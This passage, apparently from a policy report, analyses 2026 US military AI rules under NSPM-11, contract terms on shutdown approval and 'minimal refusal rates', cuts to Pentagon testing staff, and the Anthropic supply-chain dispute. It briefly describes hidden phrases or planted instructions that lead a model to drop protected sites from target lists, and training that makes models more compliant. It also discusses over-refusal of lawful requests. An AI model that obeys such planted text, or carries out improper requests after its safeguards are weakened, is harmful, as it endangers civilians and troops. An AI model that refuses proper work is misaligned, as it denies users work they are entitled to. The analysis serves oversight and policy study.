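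President Trump's NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) summarises as giving priority to AI safety, security and talent. NSM-25's companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the practical rules. It prohibited some uses, set minimum practices for risky ones, including risk assessments and realistic tests, and required agencies to catalogue and monitor their "high-impact" systems. Those duties could lengthen b and c, especially for the most dangerous uses. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC, a privacy campaign group, argues that the new order pays lip service to constitutional rights and civil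 liberties.

Some of the old protections may return. Trump ordered a new policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, which must be consistent with the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. But the old guidance ended on 5 June, and the replacement was not due for another three months. The table gives the main deadlines, counted from the date of the order.

| What NSPM-11 requires | Due in 2026 | Likely effect on the safety timeline |
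|---|---|---|
| Rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September | Depends on the text |
| New governance policy for AI in national security systems | 3 September | Could restore some checks before use |
| Purchasing rules that bring in the newest models rapidly | 3 October | Shortens b |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluation | 3 October | Brings M forward |
| Baseline practices for AI security | 3 October | Brings M forward |

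The agencies had the same 120 days to speed up purchasing and to write the standard tests. They were instructed to adopt models without delay from the start, and did not have to finish the tests first. Officials must send the testing methods to two White House advisers for review and will publish them only "where appropriate", so outsiders may be unable to judge the quality of the methods.

Under the order's termination rule, agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency can grant a waiver for up to a year, for reasons that include test and evaluation, and must report it to the White House within 30 days. Since reliability is part of the policy, an agency could in principle use the rule against a developer that keeps delivering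 faulty models, but the order's history suggests that the rule is aimed at companies that refuse the Pentagon's demands. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the order as an offer of closer cooperation to companies that comply with those demands. The order doesn't define "pattern of conduct" or specify how many refusals make one, so a cautious company may stop raising objections well before it has to.

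### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. According to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to Hegseth (Gallego, 2026), the procedures are supposed to ensure that the weapons work as expected, stay within a defined area, allow termination, and withstand enemy manipulation.

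These reviews lengthen c where mistakes are deadliest. The 2023 text also requires new testing after changes to a weapon's software, to check that the safety features still work. That would be difficult if the weapon received a new frontier model every few months. Either the testers would have to work much faster, or the weapon would have to keep an older model, which Hegseth's memo tells the Pentagon to avoid.

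Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive to fit the four pillars. Gallego objected that the deadline left little time to analyse the risks. He was concerned largely with military risks, such as an autonomous weapon attacking American or allied troops, or an enemy deliberately provoking an accident so that the host country closes its bases to the United States. He asked for answers by 26 June.

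The Pentagon has stronger reasons to revise its definitions of autonomous weapons than to rush the revision. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for tighter definitions because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. A language model that recommends targets to an officer may fall outside the Pentagon's directive even if the officer approves nearly everything it proposes. A better definition could therefore extend the directive's reviews to more systems, while a looser one would exempt some systems that are now covered.

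According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the rewrite was due by early September. The Pentagon had apparently not issued it by early December, judging by public announcements and news reports, though it might have finished a version without publishing it. The 2023 directive appears to remain in force, but the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive parts of it because it is a policy and not a statute.

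Planning for the weapons themselves has a firmer timetable. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and it is to start operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo Vincent obtained sets deadlines for choosing a commander and creating careers in robotics.

### When a developer finds a dangerous flaw

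Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of a deployed AI system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

Suppose a developer discovers that a hidden phrase in a document makes its model drop hospitals from a list of places pilots must avoid. If the customer were an ordinary business, the developer could switch the model off within minutes and install a corrected version the same day. If the customer were the military, the developer's options would depend on how officials read the sentence in the contract.

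| Reading | What the developer could do about the flaw | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval covers every action | Switch the model off or correct it once officials agree | Officials take too long to answer |
| Approval covers only modification | Supply a correction once officials agree, but never switch the model off | The flawed model stays in use until the correction is ready, unless officials stop it |
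| The developer must have no technical means of access | Send a warning and a new version for the government to install | The developer can't see how the model behaves in military use |

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (2026), by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, interprets the sentence as banning "kill switches" without the government's approval. The law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) quotes the prohibition without the exception, which makes it sound absolute. The grammar supports either reading, because the words about approval come directly after "materially modify" and may apply only to that phrase. The word "capability" could rule out technical access itself, because a company that promises not to use an off switch still has one. But the order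 accepts "contractual clauses" as a way to comply, so a promise may be enough.

The time that troops spend with the flawed model is the sum of four delays:

exposure = noticing + reporting + approval + installation

However it is read, the sentence adds time for approval. If the government runs its own copy on a network that the developer can't reach, it will probably also take longer to notice a flaw and install the fix. The developer might never learn of a flaw that shows up only in classified work.

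There are good reasons to require government approval before a supplier changes or switches off a system. A supplier that switched off a system during an operation could get people killed, and an enemy who broke into the supplier could use the same switch. Unannounced changes also undermine testing, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Requiring approval keeps the fielded model the same as the approved one, but it also creates a lot of work for a government that wants every new model within 30 days.

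The rule still allows a dangerous model to be shut down. The order defines controllability as requiring that someone can take corrective action, and that someone can be the government. The weak point is how quickly officials would act on a developer's warning. Nothing in the public text requires a developer to report flaws or an official to respond within a set time. The order defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting and repairing malfunctions, but never uses the term. It may appear in the classified annex that Trump also ordered.

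A contract could solve most of this by naming an official who is always on call, requiring an answer within an hour, and letting the developer suspend the most dangerous functions if no answer comes. It would also have to state that reporting a flaw never counts towards a "pattern of conduct", because a developer with several flaws to report might otherwise worry about its contract.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

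The terms discussed so far change how the government tests and uses a finished model, but others could change the model itself. An "any lawful use" clause permits the military to use a model for anything legal, but the model may still refuse a request because its developer trained it to. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A customer who has paid for every lawful use will want a model that doesn't refuse lawful requests.

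An updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, which the Pentagon released to the news site, shows how such a wish can become a specification. The document, labelled P00003, lists the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI must deliver. These models are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines.

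Both parties deny agreeing to this. OpenAI said that the document seemed to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the files was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and some days after that said that it was not the final version. The lawyer promised to provide the correct document but did not say when. A separate document shows that OpenAI agreed to a version P00003 on 6 February 2026, but not what text that version contained.

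According to OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. There is no good evidence that OpenAI agreed or built one. The 27 February agreement on classified networks has a section with the same Mission Models heading, but the government redacted the section's entire text. The Pentagon's denial covers only a phrase, so the contract could pursue the same aim in other words.

A developer could meet such a term by changing the model's standing instructions or switching off the separate filters that block some requests, both of which are easy to reverse. It could also fine-tune the model on military tasks and reward it for complying, which changes the model's weights. A model trained to comply with requests about air strikes may also become more compliant with other kinds of requests. If the developer reused the same data or methods for its civilian models, the contract would affect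 them too.

Whether fewer refusals make a model less safe depends on which refusals disappear. In a hypothetical example, a military unit sends a model 10,000 requests, of which 9,900 are proper and 100 are ones the model should refuse. The developer then produces two new versions.

| | Original model | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper requests refused (of 9,900) | 495 | 99 | 159 |
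| Improper requests refused (of 100) | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Total refusals | 585 | 189 | 189 |
| Refusal rate | 5.85% | 1.89% | 1.89% |

Version A is better at telling proper requests from improper ones, and its refusal rate is lower only because it refuses fewer proper requests. Version B is more compliant overall, and it carries out 60 improper requests that the original would have refused. Both versions would equally satisfy a contract that specifies only the refusal rate. Version B is probably easier to make, so a developer in a hurry would have a reason to choose it. A better contract would set separate limits on proper requests refused and improper requests carried out.

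Refusing legitimate requests can do harm in military work. A medic who asks how a nerve agent affects breathing needs an answer, and so does an analyst who asks how a missile's fuse works. Some requests that a developer rightly refuses from the public are also proper when they come from a lawful military user. Other refusals protect the military. A request may come from an enemy who has stolen a password or hidden instructions in a captured document, or it may be an unlawful order. The model may also lack the information to answer. The right reply is then "I can't identify this vehicle", but a model that has learned to avoid refusing might guess.

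Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who criticised the 2025 contracts, told The Intercept that minimal refusal "is likely referring to little or no safeguards on the model". She may be right, but the document doesn't describe the requests in question, and Version A would also fit its wording. Khlaaf also worries about private companies deciding on targeting recommendations or the limits of a state's military conduct, because these are the state's obligations. On that view, a developer's refusals are a poor substitute for a military that checks its own systems.

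### The people who do the checking

The Pentagon's independent checks have become weaker. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed, to find out whether new weapons work in realistic conditions before troops depend on them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The table combines that report's figures with the starting number of posts from Military Times. The last row is a simple division that excludes military staff.

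| | Before the order | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Weapons programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The office had filled 106 of its 126 posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In a letter the U.S. Senate (2026) published in August, members of both armed services committees put the cut to the budget at almost 80 per cent. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that no law required, and he expected to save $300 million a year. The lawmakers had not seen the analysis behind that figure and asked for it.

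Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. GAO reports this as a risk and did not identify a weapon in which it had happened. The list is also shorter partly because some tests were completed and some programmes were cancelled.

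Most frontier models are never reviewed by this office, because it oversees weapons rather than workplace software. Its role matters when a model is part of a weapon or command system, but its oversight is limited there. The office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on the military's "middle tier" route, which skips many of the usual steps to field equipment quickly. The staff worried that the armed services might use that route to avoid tests. The reorganisation also closed the directorate for emerging technologies, although it created new units for cyber and space.

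The Pentagon's Responsible AI division, a separate team, is also short of people. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) summarises another GAO audit, from October 2026, which found that the division had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. Some of that delay must date from the previous administration, so haste under Hegseth can't be the only cause.

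### Does a demanding buyer get reliable models?

Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, also of the AI Now Institute, made a broader criticism in April 2025, before the Pentagon had signed any of the frontier contracts. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* starts with how engineers assess nuclear plants and weapons. Society first decides how much risk it will accept, and the builder must then show that the system stays below that threshold. Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have replaced this method with vaguer ideas of "safety" and have used talk of an arms race to justify accepting more risk. They call this "safety revisionism" and expect a race to the bottom that would leave the United States less secure. They recommend holding frontier models to the standards that defence systems already must meet.

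A counterargument is that military buyers also want reliable, controllable AI, because their own people suffer when a weapon fails and an army has no use for a system it can't control. The White House makes this case in its fact sheet on NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), which promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". The Air Force and NASA set a precedent in the 1960s by buying dependable microchips. If the Pentagon paid for reliability in the same way, developers would have a reason to do research that civilian customers might not fund, and their civilian models could also benefit.

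Both arguments assume high military standards, but they differ over whether the Pentagon will insist on them. To do so, it must be able to tell a reliable model from an unreliable one and be willing to reject the unreliable one, even if this means waiting. Chips are fairly easy to test because engineers can run thousands of identical ones until they fail. A frontier model can pass every test on familiar tasks and still fail on an unusual one, and peacetime use may not reveal the weakness. Buying models therefore takes more testers than buying chips, but the Pentagon has reduced its independent test staff and told its AI office to judge suppliers by how quickly they deliver. On present evidence, Khlaaf and West's prediction is the better one, although the testing methods that NSPM-11 requires could change this if they are good and the Pentagon applies them before it fields a model.

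Even a very demanding buyer would pay for only part of alignment. NSPM-11 defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives", and does not limit what the objectives may be. A model that faithfully carried out every instruction, including a commander's unlawful one, would meet that definition. The order also requires systems to operate within the law, but it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for that. The Pentagon therefore has a strong interest in models that don't malfunction, but much less interest in paying for a model that would refuse its officers.

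## How developers compete for government custom

The Pentagon can insist on an "any lawful use" clause only if some developer will sell it good models on those terms. Anthropic refused in February 2026, and by May eight other companies had agreed to supply the military's classified networks. A developer that wants to limit military use of its models therefore has to consider its rivals, because refusing may lose it the business without changing what the military can buy.

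### An illustration with two firms

Suppose that two equally good firms can supply a government contract worth 200. The numbers are invented. The government wants an "any lawful use" clause, and a firm that accepts it pays a cost, R, because some of its staff resign and some customers leave. If both firms keep their limits, they share the contract. If only one accepts, it gets the whole contract. If both accept, they share the contract again, but each also pays R. One firm's result is then:

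| | Rival keeps its limits | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its limits | 100 | 0 |
| Firm accepts | 200 − R | 100 − R |

If R is 40 and the rival keeps its limits, a firm gets 160 by accepting and 100 by keeping its own limits. If the rival accepts, the firm gets 60 by accepting and nothing by keeping its limits. A firm does better by accepting in both cases, so both accept and get 60 each, although they would have got 100 each if both had kept their limits. Accepting always changes a firm's result by 100 − R, so the same happens for any R below 100. When R is above 100, accepting leaves a firm worse off, and both keep their limits.

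The buyer has more bargaining power when there are more suppliers. If eight firms share the contract, each gets only 25 while they all refuse the clause, so the first to accept it gains as long as R is below 175. Firms also differ in how much they mind the clause, and the buyer needs only one to accept it. If each firm has a 30 per cent chance of not minding it, the chance that at least one will accept is 51 per cent with two firms and 94 per cent with eight, assuming they decide independently.

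Unlike an ordinary customer, a government can also punish refusal. Suppose R is 130 and the government inflicts a loss of 50 on a firm that refuses after its rival has accepted. The firms still do best if both refuse. But a firm that expects its rival to accept will lose 30 by accepting and 50 by refusing, so it accepts too.

The actual sums at stake were small. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government was $3.5 million, for training the military's cyber command to use AI. Even a modest R should outweigh that for a company with billions in revenue. Developers that accepted the clause must have expected more from it, such as larger contracts later or protection from official anger, or believed the military should have their models.

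### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong and sets out the facts that neither side disputes. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not enforce these limits itself, because it could neither see nor block the military's requests. The limits did not seem to trouble the Pentagon at first, and it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

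Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. That limit could lapse when models improve, so it delays such use, and removing it shortens the time between harmless and high-stakes use (c in the previous section). The surveillance limit was also partly about reliability, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Amodei worried mainly that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a perfectly reliable model would make that problem worse.

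The main events, from the court's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon tells Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" if Claude is to join GenAI.mil. Anthropic gives up most restrictions but keeps two |
| 24 February 2026 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept |
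| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk and notifies the company |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the measures before it |
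| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a separate designation |
| 1 May | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight other companies |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the separate designation |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. The Pentagon already had an alternative supplier. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator who wrote to Hegseth about the contracts in July, cites a news report of 23 February that xAI had agreed to put Grok on classified systems.

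Hegseth also threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel production, to obtain Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. President Trump announced the government-wide ban more than an hour before the deadline.

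The talks seem to have failed mainly over surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites a New York Times report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wanted to use Claude on bulk commercial data about Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. American agencies can buy such data from brokers without a warrant. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, use Claude on material collected under the foreign surveillance law, but it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data.

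### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours. It accepted use "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the company kept three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI relies heavily on technical controls. The models run only in the cloud, so nobody can install them on a drone, and OpenAI operates the safety filters. It also has security-cleared staff working alongside the military.

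The contract's wording is weaker than that list. The published clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, and President Trump has since ordered it to rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. The published extract names the 2023 version of the directive, but it has no general wording that excludes later changes to the rules. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted in Transformer, also notes that the published text doesn't settle whether OpenAI's filters or the "all lawful purposes" clause should prevail if the filters block a lawful use.

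On 2 March, after protests, OpenAI and the Pentagon added to their agreement a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had reportedly failed over the same issue three days earlier. The Pentagon may have given OpenAI a promise that it had refused Anthropic, or the words "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" may permit more surveillance than Anthropic would have accepted. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered other companies terms that he did not offer Anthropic, and whether all eight contracts were alike.

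Google signed in late April and accepted more of the Pentagon's terms. In the agreement, the two state that Gemini isn't meant for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. But according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI had at least some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of surveillance and Google had none. He cautioned that OpenAI had published a smaller part of its contract, so unpublished clauses might undo its assurances.

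Less is known about xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Nolan reports that it accepted similar "all lawful use" terms. Warren asked the Pentagon how xAI's February terms differed from the later ones, which suggests she had not seen the contract. The Intercept noticed that its documents on OpenAI include a "System Oversight" section, whose contents the government blacked out, but those on xAI and Google do not. The difference may mean little, because the site was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network agreements.

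The U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gave the full list of companies on 1 May: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All are to provide their technology for "lawful operational use". The eight compete with Claude to different degrees, since Nvidia mainly makes chips, Amazon and Oracle sell cloud computing, and Reflection, as Warren pointed out, had yet to release a model.

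The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. This is a sensible aim that also benefits safety, since a buyer with alternatives can drop an unreliable model. But Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the agreements would push Anthropic to give way, and she objected to using other suppliers as pressure. The Pentagon could have had both motives, since having several suppliers would serve both.

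Some developers dropped limits on military and surveillance work before the dispute over classified networks. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, and withdrew the promise in February 2025. Competition for government work may have influenced both decisions. Google still doesn't accept every project. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* notes that in February 2026 the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review.

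### Who should decide what is allowed

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but can't remove Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A patchwork of company rules could also leave a commander unsure which software will work for which mission.

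Michael raised a practical version of this worry. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials could call the company to request an exception to one of its limits. Waiting for a supplier's answer could delay an urgent operation. Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president in January. According to the court's order, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

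Amodei accepts much of the democratic argument, and he acknowledged in his public refusal that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He held that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a job it can't do safely, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A limit that both sides know before they sign also differs from a veto in the middle of a battle. The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from somebody else, but the Pentagon needed evidence that Anthropic was dangerous before forbidding its contractors to deal with the company at all.

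The courts disagree about whether the government had legal grounds to act against Anthropic. Hegseth used two laws, one of which, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for public criticism. The government's entire official rationale was a four-page memo by Michael that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

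The other law, from 2018, is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's opinion, in which two of the three judges held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive if it may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic had shown that it can't reach or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The majority answered that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't use AI systems that are never updated.

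That reasoning could apply to any frontier developer, since they all shape their models through training. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable", which is also true of Claude's rivals. Anthropic differed from them because it refused the government's demands. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

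The two courts also disagree about why the government acted, and this affects other suppliers. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. If so, a developer might safely refuse in private. The appeals court upheld the designation and found that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. If that is right, a developer that refuses in private also risks the penalty in the example above.

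Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced whether it would do so when he wrote on 20 November. Even a complete victory would remove only the penalty for refusing. Anthropic would still have to compete with other suppliers because, as Lin stressed, the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

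### What staff and customers did

In 2018, staff opposition led Google not to seek a renewal of its work on Project Maven, in which its software identified objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees had signed a letter against the project. The Pentagon had other options even then. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes the head of the Pentagon's innovation unit, who said in 2019 that 60 companies had applied for the unit's latest AI project.

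In 2026 nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the classified agreement when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about a thousand. Google signed the agreement anyway. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs have weakened the staff's position, and that after 2018 the company closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. One Google researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the agreement.

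Alex Turner, an alignment research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, spent two months trying to stop the deal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes the attempt. A Google director resigned over the military contracts in June, as did Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, in October (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*; Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). A few departures are a small loss for a company of Google's size, but they could still matter for safety if the people who leave are the ones most inclined to object when a model is not ready.

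The damage to OpenAI was more visible. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, employees objected, and at least one senior staff member resigned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The protests did not stop the deal, but they probably contributed to the new surveillance clause of 2 March.

R therefore seems to fall as more companies accept. OpenAI signed on the day the government banned Anthropic, and the contrast drew attention. Google signed two months later and could point out that it was not the only one. The Google researcher thought the company hoped that people had moved on and that "this is the new normal". The example above uses a fixed R, so it understates how quickly other firms can drop their limits once the first has done so.

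### Did Anthropic lose or gain?

Anthropic lost some business. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the California court that if the full measures returned, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients.

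Yet Anthropic's total revenue more than tripled between early March and the end of July. The increase, $46 billion a year, is about ninety times the public-sector revenue the company had expected for 2026. Most of an earlier rise, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in early March, must have come before the ban of 27 February, so it is weak evidence for Poulson's view that the dispute had not hurt the company.

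Some of this growth may have come from people who admired the refusal or left ChatGPT in protest, but the totals don't separate them from customers who wanted a better coding tool. The totals also don't show that a developer could survive the full punishment, because from 26 March the California court's order suspended potentially the most expensive measure, the ban on dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. When the government told Lin that Anthropic's valuation had risen, she replied that this reflected the protection her order had given the company.

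The quality of Anthropic's product also protected the company. The two firms in the example are equally good, but the Pentagon found Claude hard to replace. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Claude to help identify targets in Iran after Hegseth's ban. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. News reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use Mythos. A supplier has more power to insist on limits while no rival can match its product.

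### What competition has worn away

The evidence is strongest for limits on use. Within ten weeks of Hegseth's ultimatum, the Pentagon had replaced one supplier that insisted on two binding limits with eight that accept lawful use in general. Anthropic, the supplier it replaced, had given up most of its other restrictions to try to stay. Google, which signed after OpenAI, got weaker terms. This is close to the result in the example when R is low, though the threat of punishment makes it impossible to tell how much of this competition alone would have caused.

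Competition may also affect alignment training, which shapes how the model itself behaves. The evidence shows pressure on developers, but does not establish that any of them has trained a model to be less aligned in order to win a contract. Google's promise to adjust its safety settings and filters mostly concerns software around the model, which engineers can change without retraining it. Bullock reads the duty more broadly, as an obligation to remove any technical safeguard that prevents a lawful use, and on that reading it could extend to what the model learned in training. The disputed OpenAI document about "minimal refusal rates" also shows what the customer would like. OpenAI denies agreeing to it and says it will not supply "non-safety trained models".

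The dispute is least informative about how long developers test their models, because the parties argued over contract terms, not test schedules. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluated each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it for operations. Developers run their own tests before that stage, and a rival's offer could tempt a developer to shorten them. Finding out whether this happens would require comparing how long developers tested similar models with and without a government deal in prospect.

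OpenAI says it initially stayed out of classified work because "we did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". It then signed on the day its competitor was expelled, in a deal that Altman called "definitely rushed". The safeguards may well have been ready by then, since OpenAI says it had been working hard on them, and Altman may have meant that only the negotiations were rushed. But a company that judges its own readiness will find it harder to wait when a large customer suddenly becomes available. The Google researcher who spoke to Nolan saw "huge risks" in supplying general-purpose models that nobody had specifically trained or evaluated for surveillance or weapons.

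### Selling in order to have influence

Some people in the industry think that safety-minded developers should sell to the military because they worry about how it will use AI. They argue that the armed forces will use AI anyway, and that if careful developers refuse, the work will go to suppliers who may care less about safety. A careful supplier can explain where its model fails, watch for misuse and help write the rules. OpenAI makes this argument for its own agreement, under which alignment researchers with security clearances will advise on the military's use of its models. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and opposed Anthropic's designation.

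Anthropic followed the same strategy before the dispute, supplying the Pentagon for about two years while keeping its limits. But it had little idea what the military was doing with Claude. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI's cloud arrangement may let it see more of what the military does with its models, if the filters and cleared staff work as OpenAI describes.

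Seeing a problem is useful only if the supplier can act on it. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. That threat is weak with seven other companies on the list, and Anthropic's experience suggests that carrying it out could be expensive. A supplier that works with the military probably has most influence over technical questions, such as which tasks a model gets wrong, because the military also wants to know the answers. It has much less influence over a use that officials want and the supplier opposes.

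Google's work after Maven suggests that a developer can accept some military projects and refuse others. Google stopped work on drone footage but went on to detect corrosion on Navy ships and support aircraft maintenance for the Air Force, as Trope describes. A company could choose its projects like this when each needed its own software. Such choices are harder with a general-purpose model under an "any lawful use" clause, because the model that schedules repairs can also help choose targets.

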